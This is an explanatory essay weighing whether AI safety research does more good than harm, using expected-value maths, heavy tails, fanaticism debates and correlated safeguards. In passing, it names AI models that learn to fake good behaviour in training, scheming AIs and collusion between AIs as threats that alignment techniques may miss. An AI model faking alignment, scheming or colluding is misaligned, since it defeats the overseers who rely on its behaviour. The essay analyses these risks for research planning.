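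An AI that reliably does what people want can also serve people with bad aims. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) calls it "a contingent empirical question" whether alignment work will make catastrophic misuse more likely. Governments and companies could also use alignment methods to control what people learn from AI, and *Position* (2026), a paper on censorship, says documented cases are already emerging. The size of the harm depends mostly on who controls the models, and testing the models cannot show that.

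### The near-miss argument

Some futures could be worse than extinction. People who worry about this use the term "s-risks" for risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, MichaelStJules (2021) asked why anyone should expect AI safety work to reduce s-risks more than it increases them.

An AI with goals unrelated to human values, such as making paperclips, might kill everyone but would have little reason to fill the universe with suffering minds. An AI with goals close to human values would care about minds, so a small mistake could be terrible. For instance, a programming error might make it maximise suffering instead of minimising it. *When is AI safety research harmful* also mentions the argument that nearly right goals may be worse than completely wrong ones. If so, safety research does harm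 when it brings an AI's goals closer to human values without getting them fully right.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who declared a conflict of interest, replied with the image of a dartboard. The bullseye is a future that people want, and some other areas of the board are futures full of suffering. A dart that misses the board stands for the paperclip maker and scores zero. Byrnes agreed that improving one's aim could be harmful if the dart would otherwise miss the board, but he thought this was unlikely. He argued that every developer wants an AI to do what the developer intends, and that the obvious techniques are good enough to hit the board even without safety researchers' work. Better aim then mostly moves the dart from the bad areas towards the bullseye. He added that this holds for the type of AI he considers most likely, and that another type might end up with random goals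 despite reasonable efforts.

The expected value of safety work depends heavily on what would happen without it. Let a flourishing future be worth 1, an empty one 0, and one full of suffering −s. Suppose the future would be empty without the work, and that the work leads to flourishing with probability q and to suffering with probability 1 − q. The expected gain is q − (1 − q)s, which is positive only if q is greater than s/(1 + s). If the suffering is as bad as the flourishing is good, q must exceed 50%, and if it is nine times as bad, 90%. If the future would instead have been full of suffering and the work makes it flourish, the gain is 1 + s, so the work is more valuable the worse the suffering would have been.

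MichaelStJules was not persuaded that the dart would hit the board by default, or that better aim would help once it did. A better-aligned AI might create many more minds, some of which could suffer, and it might come into conflict with other agents. Byrnes answered that safety research includes asking whether to give an AI the full range of human values. Researchers might find this too dangerous and recommend something more modest, such as an AI that carries out limited tasks.

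By the end, Byrnes and MichaelStJules agreed that some safety research has almost no downside and some has a serious one, but they probably still disagreed about how much there is of each. Byrnes thought most technical research has almost no downside. MichaelStJules quoted Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, who had found nearly every AI project he investigated about as likely to do harm as good. Byrnes suspected that this applied mainly to policy work. Byrnes's reply weakens the general argument, because developers do try to make AI follow their intentions. It is less reassuring about technical work meant to give AI rich human values.

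### Doubts about the value of survival

As noted earlier, for work that could prevent or cause extinction, the value of the future cancels out of the ratio of upside to downside. This holds only if survival is better than extinction on average. If the average surviving future is bad, preventing extinction counts as a harm and causing it counts as a benefit. If that future is worth roughly nothing, the upside and downside are limited to the effects on people alive today.

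*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) considers the case where nobody has any idea whether the far future will be good or bad. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill had estimated that 10^24 people might live in the future. On that figure, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 10^16 lives, provided that those lives are good. The preprint points out that forecasts in economics, politics and demography become unreliable within decades, and argues that we may be equally ignorant about whether the far future will be good. Good and bad futures of the same size are then equally likely and cancel out, which leaves only the people the catastrophe would kill. With 8 billion people alive, the same reduction in risk saves 80 lives on average. The preprint concludes that some global health charities would then do more good for the money.

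The cancellation has to be almost perfect, though. If a good future has a 50.1% chance and an equally large bad one 49.9%, the average is 0.2% of the original value, or about 2 × 10^13 lives for the same reduction. If the percentages are reversed, preventing extinction does harm on the same scale. The forecasting record shows that we know very little about the far future, but we can't conclude from it that the odds are exactly even.

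*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* warns that survivors might spread factory farming through space or run simulations full of suffering minds, and says that nobody knows how likely or how large the best and worst outcomes are. Jacy Reese Anthis, a social scientist, scored the strength of arguments that the expected value of the future is positive or negative. When different people's scores are combined using different methods, about 30% of the totals are highly negative, 40% are weakly negative, 30% are weakly positive, and almost none are highly positive. These percentages are shares of the totals, so they do not mean that the future has a 70% chance of being bad. Anthis urges readers to treat all such estimates with great scepticism.

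A more hopeful argument from the discussion of s-risks is that humanity, if it survives, might take a long time to reflect on what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. Even people who care mainly about preventing suffering could prefer this to the alternatives. But it depends on the survivors wanting to reflect and having the power to do so. An AI that takes over could also fill the universe with minds of its own, so a future without human control may not be empty. The value of preventing a takeover is therefore the difference in value between two futures that are both very hard to predict.

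### Which way the asymmetries point

The case for safety work with large effects is stronger when baseline risk is high, because there is more risk to remove than to add. The case is also stronger for work on problems that get worse as AI improves, such as models having knowledge useful for weapons, because ordinary progress will not solve them. Methods that leave capability unchanged also have a stronger case, because they avoid one of the main sources of harm.

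A low baseline risk counts against interventions with large effects in either direction. Research on problems that more capable models will overcome anyway has little upside. Any method that makes AI easier to sell has the downside that critics saw in RLHF. The near-miss argument counts against work that gives AI human values imperfectly, but only if the AI would otherwise have had goals unrelated to ours. Doubts about the value of survival count against work that only prevents extinction, but not against work that would improve the future if we survive, such as preventing a small group from seizing power.

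The sizes of most of these benefits and harms are still unmeasured. Nobody knows how much risk a month of acceleration adds, which decides the RLHF case, or how often reckless companies will adopt safety researchers' discoveries. Experiments and the record of past methods could help with both questions. They are unlikely to help us estimate how good the far future would be, so people will have to judge that for themselves.

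## When rare extreme outcomes decide the average

When a few outcomes are far larger than the rest, the average benefit or harm is a poor guide to the typical one. In the two invented projects below, nearly every outcome is a gain or loss of 1, but one in a hundred is a hundred times as large.

| | Project with a rare disaster | Project with a rare triumph |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 1 | 60% | 40% |
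| Loss of 1 | 39% | 59% |
| Extreme outcome | 1% (loss of 100) | 1% (gain of 100) |
| Probability of net benefit | 60% | 41% |
| Expected value | −0.79 | +0.81 |

The expected values are 0.60 − 0.39 − 1.00 = −0.79 for the disaster project and 0.40 − 0.59 + 1.00 = 0.81 for the other. In both projects, the extreme outcome contributes about five times as much as the other outcomes combined, in the opposite direction. The break-even formula still works. The average harm D in the disaster project is about 3.5, so the project would need a 78% chance of helping to break even, but it has only 60%. However, D is an average of many small losses and one huge one, and no possible outcome has a harm of 3.5.

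Experience is a poor guide to such a project. A team that ran it a hundred times would have a 37% chance of never seeing the disaster, in which case it would see an average gain of about 0.2 and conclude that the project was beneficial. The team would also need to know the chance of disaster quite precisely. If it were 1 in 1,000, with the rest of that probability shifted to ordinary losses, the expected value would be +0.1.

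The tail of a distribution is the part that contains its extreme outcomes. A tail is heavy if those outcomes are common enough to make up much of the average.

### How much a threshold leaves out

Taleb tests for heavy tails, which he calls "fat", by comparing a high threshold K with the average size of the outcomes beyond it. If the tail is thin, the ratio of this average to K approaches 1 as K rises. For example, adults over two metres tall average only slightly over two metres. If the tail is heavy, the ratio stays well above 1 however high K is. People with more than a billion dollars, for instance, have several billion on average.

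The standard heavy tail is a power law, in which the chance of exceeding x is proportional to x^−α. The smaller the exponent α, the heavier the tail. Among outcomes that exceed K, the chance of also exceeding some larger x is (K/x)^α. Adding up these chances over every x above K gives the average amount by which such outcomes overshoot K, which is K/(α − 1). The average outcome beyond the threshold is therefore:

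K + K/(α − 1) = K × α/(α − 1)

The table gives this multiple for four exponents. The last column assumes that the whole distribution follows the power law.

| α | Average outcome beyond K | Chance that an outcome beyond K is also beyond 2K | Share of the total from the largest 1% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5K | 13% | 5% |
| 2 | 2K | 25% | 10% |
| 1.15 | 7.7K | 45% | 55% |
| 1.1 | 11K | 47% | 66% |

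Suppose a project has a 1% chance of doing harm of at least K. Multiplying 1% by K treats every such harm as if it were exactly K. Taleb calculates that this understates the expected harm from such cases by about an eighth if harms follow a bell curve. If they follow a power law with an exponent of 1.16, the value behind the familiar rule that 20% of people own 80% of the wealth, the expected harm is more than seven times the estimate.

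*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that the formula for expected loss doesn't supply the probability of an event or the size of the loss. A forecast that AI has some chance of killing at least a million people gives only the probability. If deaths followed a power law with an exponent of 1.15, the average toll in such a disaster would be 7.7 million, or 5.9 million after capping deaths at the world population of about 8 billion.

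Nobody knows the right exponent, and this uncertainty raises the expected multiple. If α is equally likely to be 1.1 or 2, the multiple is equally likely to be 11 or 2, which averages 6.5. Using the average exponent of 1.55 gives only 2.8.

A wider spread of outcomes can also make success less likely without lowering a project's average result. Taleb shows this with the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the outcome follows a bell curve. Suppose a project's results average 100 and the same money would produce exactly 100 elsewhere, so the project's expected net benefit is zero. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the project has a 31% chance of beating the alternative. If the standard deviation is 4, the chance is 2%, but the rare successes are large enough to keep the average at 100. Taleb thinks venture capital typically works like this.

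Even a correct forecast can lead to ruin. In another of Taleb's examples, a fund makes 1 − x² each day, where x is the size of that day's price movement, so it profits on calm days and loses heavily on days with large movements. The fund predicts that movements will average less than 1 over a week. If they are 1 on five days and 0 on two, the average is 0.71 and the fund makes 2. If they are 0 on six days and 5 on the last, the average is again 0.71, so the prediction is still correct, but the fund loses 18. The example simplifies the story of a real investment product that collapsed in February 2018.

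### When there is no average

With a power law, doubling the size of an outcome multiplies its probability by 2^−α. If α is 3, outcomes twice as large are an eighth as likely, so they add a quarter as much to the average, and the contributions soon become negligible. If α is 1, outcomes twice as large are half as likely, so they add just as much. Each further doubling adds the same amount, so the sum grows without limit and the average is infinite, as it is for any α below 1.

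The best-known example is the St Petersburg game. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and receives 2 units if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. The expected value is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + …, or 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) points out that a 50% chance of playing has the same infinite expected value as playing for certain, and so does a game with every prize doubled. Comparing only expected values therefore leads to the absurd conclusion that all three options are equally good.

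If gains and losses both have such tails, the expected value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. It is therefore neither positive nor negative, and there is no break-even probability to calculate. The probability of net benefit still exists, but it can't substitute for the expected value.

Theorists have proposed several ways to handle infinite expected values. Some limit how good or bad an outcome can be, which makes every expected value finite. Others allow unlimited values and rank gambles without giving each one an ordinary number. *Evaluating the Infinite* assigns gambles infinite numbers of different sizes, so that a 50% chance of playing the St Petersburg game is worth half as much as the game itself. This approach must give up a standard axiom of decision theory unless it allows infinitely small probabilities.

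Deaths among people now alive cannot exceed the world's population. Such a ceiling ensures that the expected value exists, but doesn't always make it informative. For disasters that kill at least a million people, raising the ceiling a thousandfold to include future generations would increase the average toll from 5.9 million to 7.1 million if α is 1.15, but from 178 million to 5.7 billion if α is 0.5. With the lower exponent, the expected value depends mainly on the choice of ceiling.

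### The heavy tail of harm

Effective altruism, the movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited resources, relies on the claim that charitable impact is heavy-tailed, meaning that the best projects do orders of magnitude more good than average ones and account for much of the good that charity does. This is why its members put so much effort into research, and why some funders accept many failures in the hope of one great success. In *Counterproductive Altruism*, Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) argue that the reasons to expect a few projects to be vastly better than the rest are also reasons to expect a few to be vastly worse.

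Their claim is about the spread of results across many projects, whereas X is the uncertain result of one. For a funder who can't tell the projects apart, X has the same distribution as the results across all of them, because choosing a project amounts to drawing one at random. That overall distribution matters less as the funder learns more about a particular project.

One of three familiar reasons for believing in a heavy tail of benefit is that extraordinary successes exist. But charity has also had extraordinary failures, so examples support a heavy tail of harm too. In AI safety, the usual candidate for an extraordinary failure is the founding of the leading labs. People worried about AI risk founded OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written about the danger before the company existed. If these companies brought powerful AI forward by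 years, that could outweigh everything else the safety community has done. But without them, the same researchers might have built the same technology at companies that cared less about safety. The founding of these labs is good evidence that safety-minded people can have very large effects, but whether it belongs in the tail of harm or of benefit depends on what would have happened otherwise. The three labs also have overlapping histories, so they hardly count as separate cases.

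Another common reason to expect heavy tails comes from systematic studies that compare the measured effects of many projects. It is the weakest of the three reasons when applied to AI safety, because nobody has measured the net benefit of even one AI safety project. People who assume heavy tails there are extrapolating from other fields. The extrapolation has some basis, since Taleb lists firm sizes, deaths in wars and damage from natural disasters among the many things that have heavy tails.

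The last familiar reason is that charity has no efficient market. Investors quickly compete away an exceptional business opportunity, but exceptional opportunities to do good can go unused for years. Similarly, nothing reliably shuts down an exceptionally harmful charity, because the people it harms are not its paying customers. This applies well to AI safety, where "hidden failures" look like successes to the people involved.

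Kokotajlo and Oprea add new arguments, including one about crowding out. If achieving a goal would bring an extreme benefit, anyone who pursues it also risks causing an extreme harm, because they might displace somebody more competent who would have achieved it. The harm would then be as large as the benefit of success. Karnofsky's example of a method for detecting scheming AIs that pushes out a better one has this form.

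The argument shows that great harm is possible but not that it is as likely as great benefit. If a research group has a 2% chance of solving a problem that nobody else would have solved, and a 0.5% chance of displacing someone who would have solved it, the expected value is 1.5% of the value of a solution. The risk of displacement is small when few people work on a problem, and greatest when money, attention or a lab's engineering time will go to only one approach.

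Their argument from the data-generating process is that a project's effect is usually a product of several things, such as how many people it reaches and how much it helps each of them. Products of many independent factors tend to be log-normal, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a bell curve. If a result starts at 1 and ten independent factors are each equally likely to halve or double it, the median is 1, the average is 9.3, and the maximum is 1,024.

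Multiplying factors produces a heavy tail of harm only if at least one factor can be negative. AI safety research plausibly has such a factor. The effect of a safety method is roughly the number of labs that adopt it, times the number of systems each lab uses it on, times the reduction in danger per system. The last factor is negative if the method makes systems look safe without making them safe. Wide adoption then multiplies the harm, as it would the benefit. Research that no lab will ever use has a short tail of both benefit and harm.

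They also argue from the burden of proof. Before anyone has studied a project closely, the size of its effect could vary by many orders of magnitude, and they see no reason to assume this is less true of harms. This is a reasonable starting point, but it relies on ignorance about the project, so the argument weakens as people learn how that project could go wrong.

Kokotajlo and Oprea conclude that a class of projects can be net negative even if almost every project in it does good. For instance, if 99 grants each do 1 unit of good and the hundredth does 150 units of harm, the hundred together do 51 units of harm. MacAskill had suggested estimating the value of a class from its best member, which works if harm has a short tail but fails badly here. Individual grants in the class can still be good bets. A funder who could spot the hundredth grant would make only the other 99, all of which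 do good. Stopping somebody else from making the hundredth would be worth 150 units, more than all the good grants combined, so the possibility of great harm also makes prevention very valuable.

### The chance of benefit when the effect is large

If both tails are heavy, most of the cases that determine the probability of net benefit barely affect the expected value. The probability that a large effect is good is more useful.

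Suppose that 98% of a project's possible effects have size 1, and 70% of these are good. The other 2% have size 1,000. If 40% of the large effects are good, the probability of net benefit is 69.4% and the expected value is −3.6. If 60% of them are good, the probability is 69.8% and the expected value is +4.4. The probability rises by only 0.4 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice in a forecast, but the expected value changes from negative to positive.

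Karnofsky's odds fit this pattern, because they were closer to even for the very long run than for effects of smaller scope. The nearly even odds matter more to anyone who thinks most of the value lies in the very long run. The difference may arise partly because small effects mostly come from things people can check, such as whether a tool finds bugs, while large effects come from how governments and rival companies respond, which is much harder to foresee.

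Large effects that are equally likely to be good or bad can still do more harm than good on average. Suppose that benefits have a tail exponent of 2 and harms have one of 1.2. Beyond the same threshold K, the average benefit is 2K and the average harm is 6K, so 75% of these effects would have to be good to break even. The share of good effects also falls as the threshold rises. If benefits and harms beyond K are equally common, only about 14% of the effects beyond 10K are good. Someone who asks how likely a project is to help "if it matters a lot" should therefore specify how large an effect they mean.

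### Whether very small probabilities should count

Following the average can seem odder the more it depends on rare outcomes. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) gives a deliberately extreme case. A donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that are certain to save one person from malaria, or on research into computing with an exotic form of matter. The research has a minuscule chance, perhaps 1 in 10^100, of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future, so it has the higher expected value. Wilkinson uses "fanaticism" to mean the view that, for any benefit and any probability, however tiny, some finite prize is so large that a chance of winning it with that probability is better than the certain benefit.

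Many people find this absurd. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. It is hard to say how small a probability must be to ignore it. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, because that was the chance of a 56-year-old man dying on a given day, which sensible people ignore. Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768. Monton thinks the threshold is partly a personal matter and puts his own near 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of fifty-one tails in a row.

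These thresholds have very different consequences for AI safety. The philosopher Petra Kosonen assumes a 0.1% risk that AI causes extinction in the next hundred years, and that $1 billion of safety work would remove a hundredth of that risk. She considers both figures conservative. According to *Summary: Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, a forum post about her paper, the money would then lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. If smaller sums have proportionally smaller effects, we can calculate the smallest donation that would count under each threshold.

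| Threshold | Smallest donation whose effect on extinction counts |
|---|---|
| Buffon: 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion |
| Condorcet: 1 in 144,768 | $690 million |
| Monton: about 1 in 2 quadrillion | 5 cents |

If the risk were 10% instead of 0.1%, each sum would be a hundredth as large. In either case, under Buffon's rule nearly every individual donor should ignore AI safety, and Monton's rule would rarely matter.

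Kosonen argues that ignoring small probabilities does not defeat the case for AI safety work, even if the threshold for ignoring them is high. She imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and a million defence systems, each with a 1 in 200,000 chance of stopping it. Together they would almost certainly succeed. Yet if each operator follows Buffon's rule and ignores such a small chance, nobody will launch and the asteroid will hit. To avoid this, people who ignore small probabilities must consider what everyone can achieve together. The chance that safety workers and donors together make a difference is not tiny, so each of them should count it.

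In a comment on the forum summary, a reader asks why someone who cares only about consequences should consider the combined probability, since each donor controls only one donation and nobody faces the combined choice. This is a fair objection to Kosonen's repair, but the rule still leads to disaster in a world full of donors who each consider only their own donation.

Greaves and MacAskill defended acting on small probabilities by pointing out that people wear seatbelts, even though a belt is very unlikely to matter on any one trip. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, and that wearing a seatbelt may be a general policy against that risk. If so, seatbelt use doesn't support taking one-in-a-million bets. A career in AI safety, more than a one-off donation, looks like a general policy rather than a single trip.

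### What it costs to ignore them

The rule has a more basic defect, because the probability of an outcome depends on how finely one describes it. A 10% chance of extinction this century is far above every threshold in the table, but it works out to about 1 in 9 million on average for any particular hour, so a follower of Buffon who lists the hours separately may ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas (2020) make this objection in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. They also object that if one option is better than another in several unlikely cases and identical in the rest, the rule treats the two as equal, although the first is plainly better.

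They therefore construct a better version, "tail discounting", which ranks a gamble's outcomes from worst to best and disregards a small slice at each end, except to break ties. Redescribing the outcomes makes no difference, because their order stays the same. Kosonen argues that this version does not ignore extinction, because there are appreciable chances of both better and worse futures, so extinction is not at either end of the ranking. The rule may remove the most extravagant futures, such as those with 10^70 happy lives. She calculates that donating $10,000 to AI safety would still do more good than spending it on bednets, which could save 2.5 lives, provided that humanity can expect to last another 265 years.

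Tail discounting still has a problem near its threshold, where, as Beckstead and Thomas point out, a tiny difference in probability outweighs any difference in value. Helping 10^80 people with a probability just below the threshold counts as no better than helping one person with a probability just above it. And if the threshold is 0.001%, then under the rule, it is still better to give up any certain benefit for a 0.0011% chance of a large enough prize, which is hardly less of a long shot than the chances the rule excludes.

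Beckstead and Thomas's main argument applies to every alternative to fanaticism. In their example, the devil visits a dying woman who has one more year of happy life and offers her ten years with a probability of 99.9% instead. She accepts. He then offers a hundred years, with the probability again multiplied by 0.999, and she accepts that too, since each trade gives her ten times as many years and barely lowers her chance of getting them. After 50,000 trades she has less than one chance in 10^21 of living for 10^50,000 years, and she dies almost at once. Anyone who considers the final position worse than the original one must either refuse some trade, however large the prize, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C. Beckstead and Thomas call views that refuse a trade "timid" and views that accept them all "reckless".

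Refusing can look prudent, so they give a case in which each step is harder to refuse. A raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. The first proposed change makes a win save 10,000, except that one win in a hundred saves only 999. That is clearly an improvement. The next change raises the usual prize to 100,000 and lowers the unlucky one to 998. After a thousand such improvements, there is a 9.9% chance of saving an unimaginable number of people, and the unlucky win saves nobody. A timid view must reject some version of this sequence, although no step risks more than one life.

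Timid views also make choices depend on irrelevant facts. If there is an upper limit to how good the world can be, and other galaxies already contain enough happiness to bring it near that limit, then lifting a billion people out of poverty on Earth would achieve almost nothing. Wilkinson raises a similar objection using ancient Egypt instead of other galaxies. He also doubts the intuition against fanatical bets, because people have little feeling for small probabilities. In studies he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. However, the same evidence should make us doubt the tiny probabilities that advocates of fanatical bets use in their calculations.

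Fanatics also face problems. In *Tiny probabilities of great value*, Kosonen describes a fanatic who owns a ticket for a St Petersburg game with one extra happy life added to every prize. Whatever she wins will be finite, so once she learns her prize, she will pay $100 to exchange it for a new game without the extra life. She can foresee this, so she pays $50 beforehand to rule out the exchange, and has then paid to keep a ticket she already owned. Kosonen regards the debate as inconclusive because several of the principles that support fanaticism contradict one another when infinite expected values are involved. Putting a ceiling on value avoids fanaticism in theory, but Kosonen notes that if the ceiling is very high, the advice may feel just as fanatical.

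Much AI safety work can proceed without settling this dispute. For the $8 billion project in Rethink Priorities' calculator, the chance of lowering the risk and the chance of raising it were both far above even Buffon's threshold. The dispute matters for individual donors and for arguments that depend on tiny probabilities of vast futures.

Where the treatment of tiny probabilities matters, it affects harms as well as benefits. Someone who ignores a 1 in 10 billion chance that a donation prevents extinction must also ignore an equally small chance that it causes extinction, and judge the donation by its ordinary effects. Someone who accepts fanaticism about benefits has little reason to dismiss remote ways in which safety work could lead to astronomical suffering. Beckstead and Thomas think a limit on how bad things can be would be especially hard to defend. If the suffering of ten billion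 people were already close to that limit, it would make sense to accept an even chance of 10^80 people suffering instead, in return for an even chance of giving one person a second enjoyable day.

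## When effects move together

Karnofsky's odds of doing good were closer to even for the very long run than for effects of smaller scope, so whether his work helps may depend on how much is at stake. It may also depend on the same things that determine whether other people's work helps. One person's decision about a job at an AI company may also be linked to other people's decisions, since hundreds of similar people may be weighing the same offer for the same reasons.

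### Direction and stakes

The net benefit X of a piece of work is the product of a direction S and a size M. S is +1 if the work helps and −1 if it does harm, and M is the size of the effect, whichever way it goes. The covariance of S and M is the average of (S − E[S]) × (M − E[M]). It is positive if larger effects are more often good than smaller ones, and negative if they are more often bad. Multiplying out the brackets gives Cov(S, M) = E[SM] − E[S]E[M], and therefore:

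E[X] = E[SM] = E[S]E[M] + Cov(S, M)

If someone estimates how likely the work is to help, separately estimates how large its effect would be, and multiplies the two, they have calculated only the first term. When the work is as likely to help as to harm, E[S] is zero, so the expected value equals the covariance.

Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, the effect has size 100 and the work has a 60% chance of helping. In the other, the effect has size 1 and the chance is 40%. The overall chance of benefit is 50%, but the expected value is ½ × 100 × (0.6 − 0.4) + ½ × 1 × (0.4 − 0.6) = 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. Swapping the 60% and the 40% leaves the overall chance at 50% but changes the expected value to −9.9.

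The earlier formula with an upside and a downside gives the same results. In the first version, 60% of the good cases occur in the high-stakes world but only 40% of the bad ones do, so the upside U is 60.4 and the downside D is 40.6. It is a mistake to use the average size of all effects, 50.5, for both U and D.

A weak correlation between whether work helps or harms and how large its effect is can reverse a verdict. Safety work that has a 60% chance of helping overall has an expected value of zero if the chance is 49.8% in the high-stakes world and 70.2% in the other. The correlation in that case is only about −0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1. When effect sizes have heavy tails, an even weaker correlation is enough. If sizes follow a log-normal distribution whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, a correlation of about −0.03 cancels the advantage of 60% odds, and nobody could detect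 a correlation that small in a forecaster's record.

Testing AI models for dangerous behaviour may have a positive covariance. If the models are dangerous, the tests may produce evidence that persuades a company or a government to stop, which is a very large benefit. If the models are harmless, the tests mainly delay a useful product. Such work could do a little harm in most cases and still have a high expected value. Several of the actions Carlsmith hopes Anthropic will take also matter most when the danger is greatest. These include publishing demonstrations of frightening behaviour, sounding the alarm at the right time, and switching to large-scale automated alignment research.

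The covariance would be negative if companies behave worst when most is at stake. Carlsmith himself distrusts arguments that rely on Anthropic taking such actions at a crippling commercial cost. According to Zarkesh, the company was first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. But Zarkesh credits it with recent sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether restraint weakens as competition intensifies.

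The difficulty of alignment could also link direction and stakes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, argues that the company looks great if the problems are hard but within the range of its approaches, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond that. Failure in the most dangerous world need not imply a negative covariance, because M is the size of the work's effect, which can be small even when the danger is enormous. The table gives four possibilities.

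| How hard alignment is | What the company's work changes | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Little, since any lab would have managed | Either | Small |
| Within reach of its methods | It succeeds where others might have failed | Good | Large |
| Out of reach, and others would have raced on regardless | Disaster comes slightly sooner | Bad | Small |
| Out of reach, but governments would otherwise have stopped in time | Its progress makes continuing look safe | Bad | Large |

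If the last case is unlikely, the large effects are mostly good and the covariance is positive. If it is about as likely as the second case, the large effects are split about evenly between good and bad. So someone who believes that alignment is very hard also needs a view on whether anyone would have stopped.

### Many projects with the same odds

Suppose that 100 teams each run a project with a 55% chance of gaining 1 and a 45% chance of losing 1. Together the projects do good if at least 51 succeed. If the results are independent, the chance of this is 82% (from the binomial distribution). For 1,000 projects, the chance of doing good together is over 99%, because good and bad luck largely cancel out and the small average gain per project adds up. If a single cause decides all the results, the projects all succeed or all fail, and the chance stays at 55% however many there are.

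| Number of projects | Expected total | Chance of a positive total if independent | Chance of a positive total if one cause decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 55% | 55% |
| 10 | 1 | 50% | 55% |
| 100 | 10 | 82% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 99.9% | 55% |

(Ten independent projects do slightly worse than one because they have a 23% chance of a draw, with five successes and five failures.)

The expected total is the same whether the projects' effects are independent or correlated, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. A funder who cares only about expected value can ignore the correlation. But a funder can infer very little about the odds for a field from the odds for one project. If 1,000 independent teams each turned down their project because of its 45% chance of harm, they would together give up an almost certain benefit.

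The results of real projects depend partly on common causes, and even a weak common influence can matter a great deal. Suppose conditions are equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. Each project has a 70% chance of helping in favourable conditions and a 40% chance in unfavourable ones, and the results are independent given the conditions. Any one project still has a 55% chance of helping overall, and the correlation between any two is only 0.09. But the chance that 100 such projects do good in total is 51%, compared with 82% if they were fully independent. They almost certainly do good in favourable conditions and almost certainly do harm in unfavourable ones, so adding more projects only makes the total result depend more on the conditions.

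In AI safety, several conditions could affect hundreds of projects at once. Much technical work speeds up AI a little, and would look worse if faster progress turned out to be very dangerous. Much of it also assumes that future systems will resemble today's language models, and that the companies building them will adopt what researchers discover. When many safety researchers work at one company, its failures also affect many projects at once. Carlsmith lists over-exposure to a single point of failure as one reason to worry about how much of the field's talent Anthropic employs.

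A single large project can have the same effect as a common cause. If 99 projects each gain or lose 1 and one project gains or loses 1,000, the total is positive only when the large project gains. If that project has a 55% chance of gaining, the total also has a 55% chance of being positive, even if all the results are independent. When project effects are heavy-tailed, a field of thousands of projects may have odds of net benefit close to those of its largest few.

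If 10,000 independent AI safety projects of equal size each had a 51% chance of helping, the chance that they would help overall would be 98%. Someone can consistently give near-even odds both for a typical project and for the whole field, but they probably believe that the projects share important causes or that a few projects outweigh the rest. Either way, they would learn more about the field by studying those causes or those few projects than by assessing typical projects one at a time.

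### When one project changes another's effect

One project often changes how much another achieves, so their effects don't simply add up as we have assumed so far. This is called interaction, and unlike correlation, it changes the expected total.

Layers of protection are the clearest example. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing, and a disaster that happens only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail together, the chance is 10%, and nine of them add no protection. Correlation changes the average here only because the safeguards interact. Each one makes a difference only when all the others fail, so its value depends on how likely it is to work in those conditions.

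A less reliable second safeguard can therefore be the better choice if its failures are less correlated with those of the first. Suppose the existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. Adding another with the same failure rate, and a correlation of 0.5 between the failures, leaves a 5.5% chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 20% of the time, but independently of the first, leaves a 2% chance. For this reason, Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often favour techniques with unusual weaknesses over more dependable ones with familiar weaknesses.

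They also tried to find out how far the weaknesses of existing techniques overlap. They took seven alignment techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability, or a model that learns early in training to fake good behaviour. Five of the seven conditions threaten all three of the techniques that are cheapest to add to current systems:

- RLHF;
- a variant in which an AI gives the feedback, guided by written principles;
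- training a strong model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor.

By contrast, debate between AIs and representation engineering, which edits a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, share only one weakness. Either might fail if a model behaves well in training but generalizes incorrectly to new situations. The two could therefore complement each other, although it is still unclear whether debate works in practice.

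Dung and Mai analyzed how the techniques ought to behave and ran no experiments. Two techniques may share a weakness and still fail on different occasions, so a count of shared weaknesses can't supply the correlation needed in the calculation above. Their table and text also disagree about whether one technique, iterated amplification, is vulnerable to deception and to collusion between AIs. They left out monitoring and outside evaluation, which may well fail in different conditions from training methods. The finding about the three cheap techniques is more secure, because all three adjust the same kind of model after the same kind of initial training. Another team working on one of these probably adds less to safety than its success rate would suggest.

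Interaction can also make projects worth more together than the sum of their separate effects. Carlsmith points out that many proposals to slow or halt AI development are meant to buy time for safety research. Suppose that research alone would lower the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, a pause alone would lower it by 3, and both together would lower it by 9. Research then adds 6 points if there is a pause and 2 if there is not. With a 10% chance of a pause, the expected effect of the research is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4 points. This holds even if the research doesn't affect whether a pause happens.

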